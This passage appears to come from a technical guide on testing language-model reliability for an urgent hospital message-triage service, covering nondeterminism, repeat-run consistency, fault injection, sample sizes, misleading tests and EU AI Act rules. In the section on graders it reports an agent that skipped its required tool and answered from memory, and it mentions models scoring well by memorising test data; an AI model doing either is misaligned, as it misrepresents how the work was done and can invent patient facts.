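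## Variation between identical requests and after model updates

A model may answer differently even when the message and its layout stay exactly the same. Yun and colleagues found that asking the same treatment question twice led to different conclusions in about 24% of pairs. Part of this variation comes from random token selection, and part from the computers that run the model. The provider may also later change the model or the service, which can change many answers at once.

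### Why identical requests get different answers

At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same request should get the same answer.

Language models often give different answers to identical requests, even at a temperature of zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

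The cause is rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

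The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how busy it is. The server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up long sums differently for batches of different sizes. A customer sees variation only because other people's requests change the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that results vary because numbers are added in whatever order the processors finish, since the same batch gives exactly the same result every time.

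These rounding differences are tiny, so they change the chosen token only if two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 token choices by a small model when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices where the two leading tokens had the closest scores. When the researchers ran each text alone a second time, no token changed.

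After one token changes, the rest of the answer can change too. If every token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 400-token answer would have about a 53% chance of at least one change. Most changes are as harmless as the one about Queens, but a change in the middle of a model's reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

Random sampling adds far more variation in wording than rounding does. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers were distinct at a temperature of zero, compared with nearly all at 0.7. Some models don't let customers turn sampling off. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) reports that the GPT-5 models it used to grade coursework required a temperature of at least 1. When GPT-5-mini graded 23 students' work five times, one student's total varied by 6.5 points.

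### Which decisions are most exposed

Rounding matters most for borderline cases. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times while varying the requests processed alongside them, and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. This held for every model and chip they tested. In the triage service, rounding is therefore unlikely to change the label of a message that the model labels "emergency" with 99.9% probability, but a message at 52% could get either label.

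Harder questions also get less consistent answers. *Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash, and DeepSeek-R1 in ophthalmology* measured agreement between three runs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement fell from 0.885 on the easiest questions to 0.801 on the hardest.

With some models, the software can read the probability of the token "emergency". If it compares that probability with a fixed cut-off, as recommended in an earlier section, random sampling no longer affects a one-word label. With a cut-off near 1%, rounding should rarely change the label either. This protection is weaker if the model reasons before answering, because the reasoning can vary.

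Agents have further sources of variation. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that one different token can lead to a different tool call, and that tools may return different data each time. Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but a seed cannot stop a database from changing or keep the server's load constant.

### What it costs to remove the variation

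A developer who runs the model on their own computers can make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This method is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, writing 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 with the lab's improved version. If each answer slowed down by the same factor, a four-second triage answer would take about 6.5 seconds and miss the five-second deadline. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a widely available program for running models.

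Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compare other remedies:

- Storing numbers with more digits (32 bits instead of 16) prevented every token change in their test, but needs about twice the memory and computing.
- Rechecking only the closest choices means repeating between 8% and 18.6% of the steps.
- Training a small model to prefer clearer choices reduced token changes by 35%, but lowered its accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

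In the same paper, batching had no effect on one model's scores with texts of 512 tokens, but it affected more than half of the steps with texts of 256 tokens. A developer who tests messages of only one length could therefore wrongly conclude that rounding doesn't affect the service.

Removing the variation doesn't make the answers more accurate. A model with no variation gives a borderline message the same label every time, and that label may be wrong.

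### Random errors and fixed errors

Suppose a model labels each emergency correctly with 95% probability, independently on every run. The probability that it gets one emergency right in all of five runs is 0.95⁵, or 77%. A second model always gets the same 95% of emergencies right and the same 5% wrong. With 200 emergencies a day, the averages are:

| | Random errors | Fixed errors |
|---|---|---|
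| Right in a single run | 190 | 190 |
| Right in all five runs | 155 | 190 |
| Missed if the majority of three runs decides | 1.5 | 10 |

Both models score 95% on a test that runs each case once. Rerunning the missed cases distinguishes the models, because the first will get nearly all of those cases right and the second will get none.

Consistent errors are easier to guard against than random ones once the developer has found them. If all the messages the second model misses are about asthma, ordinary software can send every message that mentions asthma to a nurse. Random errors have no pattern, so the service has to run every message several times or have a person check it. But consistent errors are more dangerous when nobody has found them. A patient who sends the same message again gets the same wrong label from the second model, but would probably get the right one from the first.

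Real models make both kinds of error. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) ran ten models five times on 28 tasks with particle-physics software. The models' average scores varied by only about 0.013 between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, yet 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task passed in some runs and failed in others. This is why Princeton's consistency measure, covered in the next section, assesses each task separately.

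### Separating variation between runs from variation between prompts

A standard way for factories to find out why repeated measurements differ is to have several people measure the same parts several times with the same gauge. Differences between one person's measurements of the same part show the gauge's repeatability, and differences between people show its reproducibility. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends checking both properties in medical AI.

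In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (2024), Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues applied the factory method to GPT-4 in September 2023. They treated the model as the gauge, nine prompts by different physicians as the people, and 391 simulated disaster patients as the parts. They ran every combination of prompt and patient ten times, producing 35,190 answers. Each answer was one of four colour codes, from red for immediate care to black for patients not expected to survive.

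They numbered the codes from 1 to 4 and calculated the range of the ten answers for each combination. If a model always gave the same code, every range would be zero. They then did the same across all nine prompts for each patient. Repeating the same prompt accounted for 14% of the variation, and changing the prompt accounted for about 4%. Most of the rest came from differences between the patients, as it should.

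These percentages make the model look steadier than it was. It gave the same code all ten times for only 49.3% of the combinations, and in 2.8% the answers ranged from red to black. Accuracy ranged from 46.7% to 72.0% depending on the prompt, even though the choice of prompt accounted for only 4% of the variation. The percentages are shares of the total variation, so when the patients are very different from each other, the other shares look small. A developer should also report the plain counts.

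Consistency was also a poor guide to accuracy. The most consistent of the nine prompts had the second-lowest accuracy, 54.4%. Shyr and colleagues ran medical cases 100 times per prompt on three older models and found no correlation between consistency and accuracy.

A simpler version of the method is enough for many services. A developer could run 200 messages twice with each of two prompts. If two runs of the same prompt disagree on 12 messages, and runs of different prompts disagree on 20, changing the prompt adds about 8 disagreements.

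### Repeat tests of models from 2026

Newer models are more consistent than GPT-4 was in the disaster study, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), Cai, Bi and colleagues sent 50 written cases, half of them emergencies, to six models three times each on 15 August 2026. Two urologists sorted the answers into emergency department, ordinary appointment or home care.

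| Model | Same recommendation all three times | Emergencies (of 25) sent elsewhere at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Afu | 96% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | 92% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% | 0 |
| Kimi 3.0 | 84% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 3 |

Claude's low figure is less alarming than it looks, because at least 8 of the 11 cases on which it was inconsistent were not emergencies. It never sent a non-emergency to the emergency department, so its answers in those 8 cases varied only between an appointment and home care, which would both be "routine" in the message-triage example. The other 3 cases matter more. Claude gave the wrong advice in 5 of its 75 answers about emergencies (6.7%), but 3 of the 25 emergencies (12%) got wrong advice at least once.

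In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems in early July 2026 and again about ten days later. They counted two answers as consistent if both would lead the patient to do the same thing. Answers were consistent in 94.0% of pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% for Grok 4.1. The researchers used the public websites, which don't show the exact version or settings, so they could not tell whether inconsistent answers came from chance or from a change to the product.

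Consistency was somewhat lower in *Large language models for late-life depression*, where 73% to 90% of the 30 pairs per model were consistent. The recommended urgency changed substantially in one pair for ChatGPT, two for Gemini and four for Doubao.

Models answer more consistently when a task has a clear rule. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of winning 20 game tokens and a smaller certain amount, and estimated the certain amount that each model valued as highly as the gamble. Across repeats, this amount had a standard deviation of 0.03 or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. Rewording the question shifted Opus 5's amount by up to 0.86, even with the most extreme wordings excluded, but didn't change GPT-5.6 Sol's. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable,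 which contradicts its own figures. The researchers think newer models are steadier because they tend to calculate the average payoff, which isn't possible with an unclear patient message.

A consistent model can still be a poor one. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* reports that Llama-3-8B, a small and old model, gave the same answer all three times in each of 60 cases, while GPT-5 did so in 57.

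### Updates, retired versions and faults in the service

Repeated runs on one day don't show how a model will perform a month later. In the spacecraft-law test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 improved within a month, although neither the prompt nor the model's name had changed. Even an improvement can cause problems, because a cut-off that a service chose for one version may not suit the next.

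Providers also change the software around a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent to three such changes in 2026:

| Dates | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default reasoning effort, to shorten long waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | A fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
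| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to keep answers short | Scores fell by 3% in one test |

The first two changes were attempts to reduce latency. Anthropic had found only slightly worse results at medium effort in tests before making the first change, and no loss in several weeks of testing before the third. A broader set of tests later revealed the 3% drop. The changes did not affect developers who sent requests directly to the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

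An earlier set of faults did affect direct requests. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company's system began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server on 5 August 2025. A routine change on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software drop the most probable token. Anthropic made most of the fixes and reversals between 2 and 16 September.

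The company's own tests did not detect the drop in quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from single mistakes. Early complaints also looked like normal variation. A customer would have been even less likely to notice. If the triage service had rerun 200 test cases in early August, fewer than two would have gone to the wrong servers on average, compared with about 32 in the worst hour.

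Providers can also give little explanation for faults. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) told customers that the company was investigating a possible problem, but gave no cause. On 9 November, OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026) listed 14 affected parts of the service at once. Switching to a second provider may not help, because ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026). The fallback action should therefore work without any language model.

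### Fixed versions and scheduled reruns

Many providers let customers request a specific version of a model instead of the latest one. A developer should do this and save the prompt, the settings and any patient record sent with each message. Otherwise nobody can repeat the request later. A fixed version doesn't protect against faults in the service, and it lasts only until the provider retires it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) treats whether a study can still run after ten weeks as part of its reproducibility. Before a version is retired, the developer needs enough time to run the whole test on its replacement.

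The developer can detect other changes by rerunning a fixed set of cases on a schedule, using the same route as live messages. After the faults of 2025, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems for the same reason. The developer should run the set several times at release to learn how much the results normally vary. If 10 of 200 answers usually change between runs, 40 changes would be a cause for concern but 12 would not.

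Tests are more useful if they include some very clear cases and record probabilities as well as labels. Fu and colleagues found that rounding hardly moves probabilities near 0 or 1. If the model's probability for a textbook heart attack drops from 99.9% to 90%, the label is still right, but something other than rounding has probably changed.

### Voting among several answers

A service can also send each message to the model several times and use the most common answer. In the message-triage example, a single run at the 95% setting costs 1,980 a day (10 misses and 980 false alarms). If all the errors were random and independent, taking the majority of three answers would leave about 1.5 misses and 274 false alarms, at a cost of about 420. Alerting a clinician whenever any of the three answers is "emergency" would almost eliminate misses but raise 2,656 false alarms, so it would cost more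 than a single run. If the model made the same errors on every run, neither rule would change the results.

The urology results suggest that voting may help much less than it would if errors were random. Claude's 5 wrong answers were spread over 3 emergencies, so at least one emergency got wrong advice at least twice in three runs. A majority vote would have been wrong on one or two of the 25 emergencies, or 4% to 8%, compared with 6.7% of single answers. The sample is tiny, but developers can do the same calculation with their own repeated runs before paying for three times as many requests.

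Voting also takes time. Three two-second requests sent one after another take six seconds and miss the five-second deadline. If the service sends them together, it can act as soon as two answers agree. If each answer independently has a 95% chance of arriving on time, all three arrive on time for 86% of messages, and at least two do for 99%. In practice, the delays may not be independent, because one busy server can hold up all three answers.

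Sending one request first, and two more only if the probability is close to the cut-off, avoids most of the extra requests. If each answer takes two seconds, even messages that need a vote get a label after about four seconds. However, this rule never rechecks a wrong answer that the model gives with high confidence.

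## Assembling the test before release and deciding how many cases it needs

Each test described so far covers one kind of failure, so before release a developer has to combine them, decide how many cases each needs and say which results would stop the release. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, the operating conditions and the evidence. Instead of claiming that "the triage model is 95% accurate", which includes none of these, a developer could claim that "the service misses fewer than 10% of emergencies at up to 1,000 messages an hour, judging by 300 real emergencies".

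### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, built a combined test for agents. They divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures:

| Dimension | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions, and use of time and money across identical runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy before and after tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
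| Predictability | Stated confidence with actual success, in three ways |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. One set of tasks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, files and calculations. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks. They ran every task five times unchanged and with five paraphrases. They also changed the data formats and, in a separate test, injected faults into 20% of the calls to tools and services.

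Most of the formulas are meant to separate reliability from accuracy. For outcome consistency, a task that the agent completes in a share p of its runs scores (2p − 1)². Over five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The robustness score is the accuracy under a disturbance divided by the normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1.

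Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more, especially on GAIA, though the effect varied widely between models. Even the newest models were only modestly consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

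Newer models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA their confidence was no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. A service that sends doubtful cases to a person needs confidence that predicts failure on individual cases.

The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one agent program for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, which may make the models look more consistent than they would be in use. Agents had five or ten minutes per task and got no credit for finishing sooner, so a developer of an urgent service has to add deadlines to these measures.

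The researchers also argue that greater capability will make reliability measures redundant only when models are perfectly accurate, and that current models are far from this on realistic agent tasks. A model that is always right is also consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence. Until then, two equally accurate models can still differ in whether their errors are fixed or random, the distinction drawn in the previous section.

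The objection is stronger for more accurate models, since a model that is right 99.9% of the time cannot be very inconsistent. But even a model that is always right can answer too late, and high accuracy has to hold for the messages the service will actually receive. A developer needs reworded messages and injected faults to find out whether it does.

### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing errors, delays or outages on purpose during a test. The good fault scores in the Princeton study are partly due to how mild the faults were. After each fault, the test software retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%. Since only some calls had a fault injected, the agent received a lasting fault in about 2% of all calls.

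Longer faults did far more damage in experiments by Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. They based their mix of faults on problem reports from 1,774 open-source projects that connect agents to tools. In 91% of the mix, once a fault started, it affected every later call it applied to. They ran two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent programs. The models' average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one.

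The agents still finished between 88% and 97% of their runs, so a test that counted only crashes would have missed most of the harm. The loss was 19% for converting units, which a model can do from memory, and 97% for a task that needed live data about games. Public problem reports overrepresent lasting faults, which are easier to reproduce, so the researchers describe their mix as a stress test. The two studies used different models as well as different faults, but developers should not rely on a test in which most faults clear up by themselves.

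Faults that produce no error message may be the most dangerous. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) ran five agent configurations through 120 scenarios with one fault each. The agents passed 92% of the scenarios with timeouts and other tool errors, but only 48% of those with old, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one scenario, a tool asked for India's current population returned the 2011 census figure, and three of the five agents presented it as current. Retrying raised the weakest agent's passes on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, but did little for old data. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and treat this pattern as a hypothesis.

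A retry helps only if the fault is temporary and enough time remains. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) classes brief timeouts and dropped connections as faults a retry can fix, but not suspended accounts. If the triage software waits three seconds before giving up on the first request, the second has only two seconds to succeed.

An agent that makes more calls will also encounter more faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets the fault rate for each step, at levels from 0 to 50%. At 20% per step, a five-step task has a 67% chance of at least one fault. The paper also uses matched faults for the systems it compares, so that no system scores better just because it encountered fewer.

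The triage service needs at least these seven faults in its test:

| Fault | How to cause it | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answer | Hold the model's answer for six seconds | The message goes to the nurses at five seconds, and the software ignores the late answer |
| Brief network error | Block the first request only | The software retries if time remains, otherwise uses the nurses' queue |
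| Outage | Block the model for an hour | Every message goes to the nurses, and staff get a warning |
| Malformed answer | Cut the answer off or return both labels | The message goes to the nurses |
| Old patient record | Supply last year's version | The software notices the date and marks the record as out of date |
| Empty patient record | Return a blank record for a heart patient | The software marks the record as missing, so that the model does not read it as "no heart disease" |
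| Wrong patient's record | Swap two records | The software notices the mismatch and withholds the record |

Ordinary software can carry out all of these responses, so they should work every time. Even a single failure should be fixed before release.

### How many independent cases are enough

Suppose a model misses a share p of emergencies. The probability that it gets n independent emergencies right without a single miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that misses 1% has a 37% chance of a perfect result on 100 emergencies, so such a result is weak evidence that the miss rate is below 1%. To rule out a miss rate of p with 95% confidence, the test needs enough cases that a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

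(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step uses the approximations ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. Equivalently, if a model makes no errors in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal version of this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 emergencies without a miss (299 exactly), and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

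If the test allows one miss, the probability of passing includes the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is about n = 4.74 / p. The number of cases continues to rise with each further miss:

| Misses in the test | Emergencies needed to show under 1% | Emergencies needed to show under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 474 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
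| 5 | 1,051 | 10,500 |

The developer has to choose a row before the test. Suppose the plan is 300 cases, the model misses one, and the developer then adds 174 cases to reach the next row. This gives the model a second chance to pass. If its true miss rate is exactly 1%, its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

These are numbers of emergencies, not of all messages. A random sample of 300 messages would contain only about six emergencies, so finding 300 emergencies takes about 15,000 messages. Clinicians would need 125 hours to read them at half a minute each. The triage service receives 3,000 emergencies in 15 days, but a clinic with two a day would need more than four years to collect that many, so it could not show a miss rate below 0.1% this way.

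For very rare failures, Kaur recommends tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply. In one of Kaur's calculations, a procedure exposes a fault in 90% of attempts on an unsafe system and 10% of attempts on a safe one. A single attempt then provides as much evidence about whether the system is safe as about 4,400 ordinary prompts provide about whether its failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. For triage, experienced nurses could write the messages they think the model is most likely to misread. This can reveal a dangerous weakness quickly, but it doesn't measure how often patients will run into it.

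### Why five paraphrases are not five cases

It is much cheaper to reword 300 emergencies five times than to find 1,500 emergencies. But the extra wordings add less information than new emergencies would, as with the 16 versions of each case in the ChatGPT Health study. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses a correction that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965:

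effective cases = total cases / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each case, and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same case. A correlation of 0 means the versions behave like unrelated cases, and 1 means they always give the same result. With five versions and a correlation of 0.6, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 1,500 messages count as about 441 independent cases. If the model gets all 1,500 right, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 0.7%, compared with 0.2% for 1,500 separate emergencies. At this correlation, the 300 emergencies would never count as more than 500 independent cases, however many versions were added.

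If the model passes every case, we can't estimate how correlated its results are across wordings of the same emergency, so it is safer to count only the 300 original emergencies. The other wordings are still worth including because they test whether the model is sensitive to phrasing.

The correction can be large. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about industrial maintenance, derives an average of 45 questions from each rule. Results on questions from the same rule were so strongly correlated (about 0.9) that roughly 5,200 questions counted as only about 130 independent ones. The correction widened the margin of error at 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and none of the four closest comparisons between leading models remained statistically significant.

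### A complete plan for message triage

A rule that allows few or no misses doesn't suit the triage model, which at its chosen setting misses about 5% of emergencies. Suppose the hospital decides that it could accept anything below 10%, and that its staff can read the alerts if fewer than 12% of harmless messages cause one. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a standard test for a limit of this kind. At 95% confidence, the model passes if its observed error rate is no higher than:

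limit − 1.645 × √(limit × (1 − limit) / n)

With 300 emergencies and a limit of 10%, a model passes if it misses at most 7.1%, or 21 emergencies. With 3,000 harmless messages and a limit of 12%, it passes if it raises false alarms on at most 11.0%, or 330 messages. A model with a true miss rate of 5% and a true false alarm rate of 10% would pass the first test about 95% of the time and the second about 97%. The approximation works for error rates like these, but the earlier table is safer for limits near zero.

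The whole test has eight parts, and the service must pass them all:

| Part | Cases | Limit for release |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 300 at random, each from a different patient | At most 21 misses |
| Groups of emergencies | Ten groups such as asthma, stroke and children, with 30 cases each | At most 5 misses in any group |
| Harmless messages | 3,000 at random | At most 330 false alarms |
| Paired cases | 100 pairs that differ in one fact | Both answers right in at least 80 pairs |
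| Rewordings | Five checked versions of each of the 300 emergencies | At most 30 emergencies missed in any version |
| Repeated runs | 300 emergencies and 300 harmless messages, five times each | At most 15 emergencies change label |
| Load | Ten busy periods replayed at twice their real speed, with the 300 emergencies mixed in | At least 297 emergencies get a usable answer within five seconds in every replay |
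| Faults | The seven faults above, with 50 messages each | The required response every time |

An emergency counts as a miss if the model labels it "routine". It also counts as a miss if the answer is late or unusable and no nurse reads the message within the time the clinicians have set. If a group has fewer than 30 cases in the random sample, the developer adds more from the service's records, but these count only towards the group's own limit. The load test needs ten separate periods because late answers cluster, and 50 answers delayed by the same congestion are closer to one failure than to 50 separate failures.

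The limits for the random samples follow from the formula and the rates the hospital accepts. The other limits are judgements, and another hospital could reasonably choose different ones. Apart from the load replays, the test uses fewer requests than the service handles in a day. Most of the expense comes from having clinicians find and label the cases.

The developer should write down and date the limits before anyone sees a result. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on current Australian clinical policy, raised its pass mark from 90% to 95% after its developers knew the results of an earlier version. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, scored between the two marks, with 127 of 137 answers right, or 92.7%. The uncertainty range of 87.1% to 96.0% includes both marks, so the verdict is "undecided" under either. At that score, it would take about 350 questions to show that the model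 is below 95%. The benchmark has no maximum number of questions, and its developers acknowledge that checking the verdict repeatedly as they add more would increase the chance of a wrong verdict.

The service should not be released if the test result is "undecided". If the service fails, the developer can fix it and test it again, but with new cases. Pan and colleagues would also require a retest of every affected part after any change to the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow.

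### How a test can mislead

A model may score well only because it memorised test cases that were in its training data. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, therefore recommends keeping questions or answers private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the US standards institute NIST has started an evaluation programme that hides its test data from developers. The triage service can use recent, unpublished patient messages. If the model does much better on published cases than on new ones of similar difficulty, the developer should distrust the scores on the published ones.

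Developers can also fit the prompt to the test without meaning to. They find an error, add an instruction that corrects it and run the same cases again, until the prompt handles those cases better than others. Testing on new cases prevents this only if they don't retry too often. Suppose ten prompts have a true miss rate exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck on new cases. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Developers should therefore use a separate set of messages to choose the prompt, and run the final test only on that prompt.

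Wrong answer keys can make a model look better or worse than it is. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy rose significantly without the faulty tasks. The models' confidence also looked more accurate, because the faulty keys had counted some confident, correct agents as wrong. In AusClinBench, two more answers marked wrong would have changed the verdict from "undecided" to "fail". Clinicians should therefore settle disputed labels before the test, without seeing the model's answers.

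Automated graders add errors of their own. Suppose the triage model misses 25 of the 300 emergencies, which is too many, but the grader overlooks one miss in five. The report then shows 20 misses and the model passes. When failures are rare, marking correct answers as wrong matters more. If 1% of answers are wrong and the grader flags 2% of the correct ones, most of the failures it reports are actually correct answers.

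A grader can also reward the wrong thing. In one of Iannillo and colleagues' runs, an agent was supposed to convert units with a tool but did every conversion from memory. The grader gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Answering from memory does little harm with unit conversions, but an agent that answered questions about a patient's record without looking it up would be inventing the contents.

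Asking the same model to grade an answer again is a poor check on its grading. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an answer by one model were worth only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. NAAIMES recommends comparing the grader with human judgements on a representative sample. In AgentCheck, the grader agreed with two people about as closely as they agreed with each other. Even so, Mazumder and Lia used fixed rules to decide whether an agent passed, and used the grader only to describe the agent's behaviour. The triage service can also use fixed rules, since a program can compare one-word labels. Clinicians could check free-text advice themselves, reading all 300 answers about emergencies in a few days.

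An acceptable average can hide a dangerously high miss rate in one group. Suppose the model misses 12 of 30 asthma attacks and only 6 of the other 270 emergencies. Its 18 misses are within the overall limit of 21, although it misses 40% of the asthma attacks. The limit of 5 misses per group would almost always stop a model with that miss rate. But a model with a true miss rate of 20% in a group would still pass that group's limit about 43% of the time, because 30 cases are too few to detect the problem reliably. The groups that worry clinicians most therefore need more cases.

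Developers may also have to look for groups that nobody thought to define. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures on generated mathematics problems were spread fairly evenly across the names and places in the problems but concentrated on a few particular numbers. After the test, the triage developer should sort the misses by age, symptom, message length and time of day, then check any pattern on new cases, since a pattern in one sample may be due to chance.

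### When a simpler program should replace the model

The developer should also run the full test on the simplest plausible alternative. For the triage service, that might be a list of phrases such as "chest pain" and "can't breathe". Suppose the list catches 93% of emergencies and raises false alarms on 7% of harmless messages. If a miss counts as 100 false alarms, the list's weighted error total is 14 × 100 + 686 = 2,086 a day, compared with 1,980 for the model. The difference is equivalent to about one missed emergency a day. A hospital could reasonably choose the list, which answers within milliseconds, always gives the same answer to the same message and works when the model's provider has an outage. If the list catches only 80% of emergencies, with the same false alarms, its total rises to 4,686 and the model is clearly better.

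A rule is usually the better choice when the input is already a number and experts can state exactly when to act. For example, equipment that stops a reaction above a certain temperature doesn't need a language model. Engineers can test such a rule just below, at and just above the limit instead of collecting thousands of cases, though they still have to test the sensor and the stop mechanism. They can't test a rule that reads free text this way. The phrase list would miss "its doing that thing again", and engineers need real messages to find out how often patients write like that.

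A simpler program should also take over if the model cannot meet the deadline under load, or if the service cannot collect enough cases to show that the model is safe enough. If no simpler program is good enough either, people should keep making the decision.

Often the best design uses both. Pan and colleagues recommend independent checks that an agent cannot waive. In the server example, ordinary software could refuse a second restart within an hour, regardless of the agent's output. In message triage, the phrase list could alert a clinician even when the model classifies the message as routine. If that catches 4 of the model's 10 daily misses and adds 150 false alarms, it prevents 400 units of harm and causes 150. The combination is a new system, so it has to pass the whole test.

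## What laws and safety standards require

The hospital in the previous section set its own release limits. Many urgent systems must also meet legal requirements, and engineers who build equipment such as emergency stops follow safety standards as well. The EU and US rules require evidence that a system is safe but don't set an acceptable error rate. The engineering standards do set numerical targets, and language models cannot come close to meeting them.

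### Emergency services under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places heavy duties on systems with a "high-risk" purpose. Point 5(d) of its Annex III lists systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, set priorities for dispatch, or triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples:

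| System | High-risk under point 5(d)? |
|---|---|
| Ranks emergency (112) calls by urgency and routes responders | Yes |
| Flags a waiting call as life-threatening, while a person decides what to do | Yes |
| Rates the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service | Yes |
| Transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out keywords | No |
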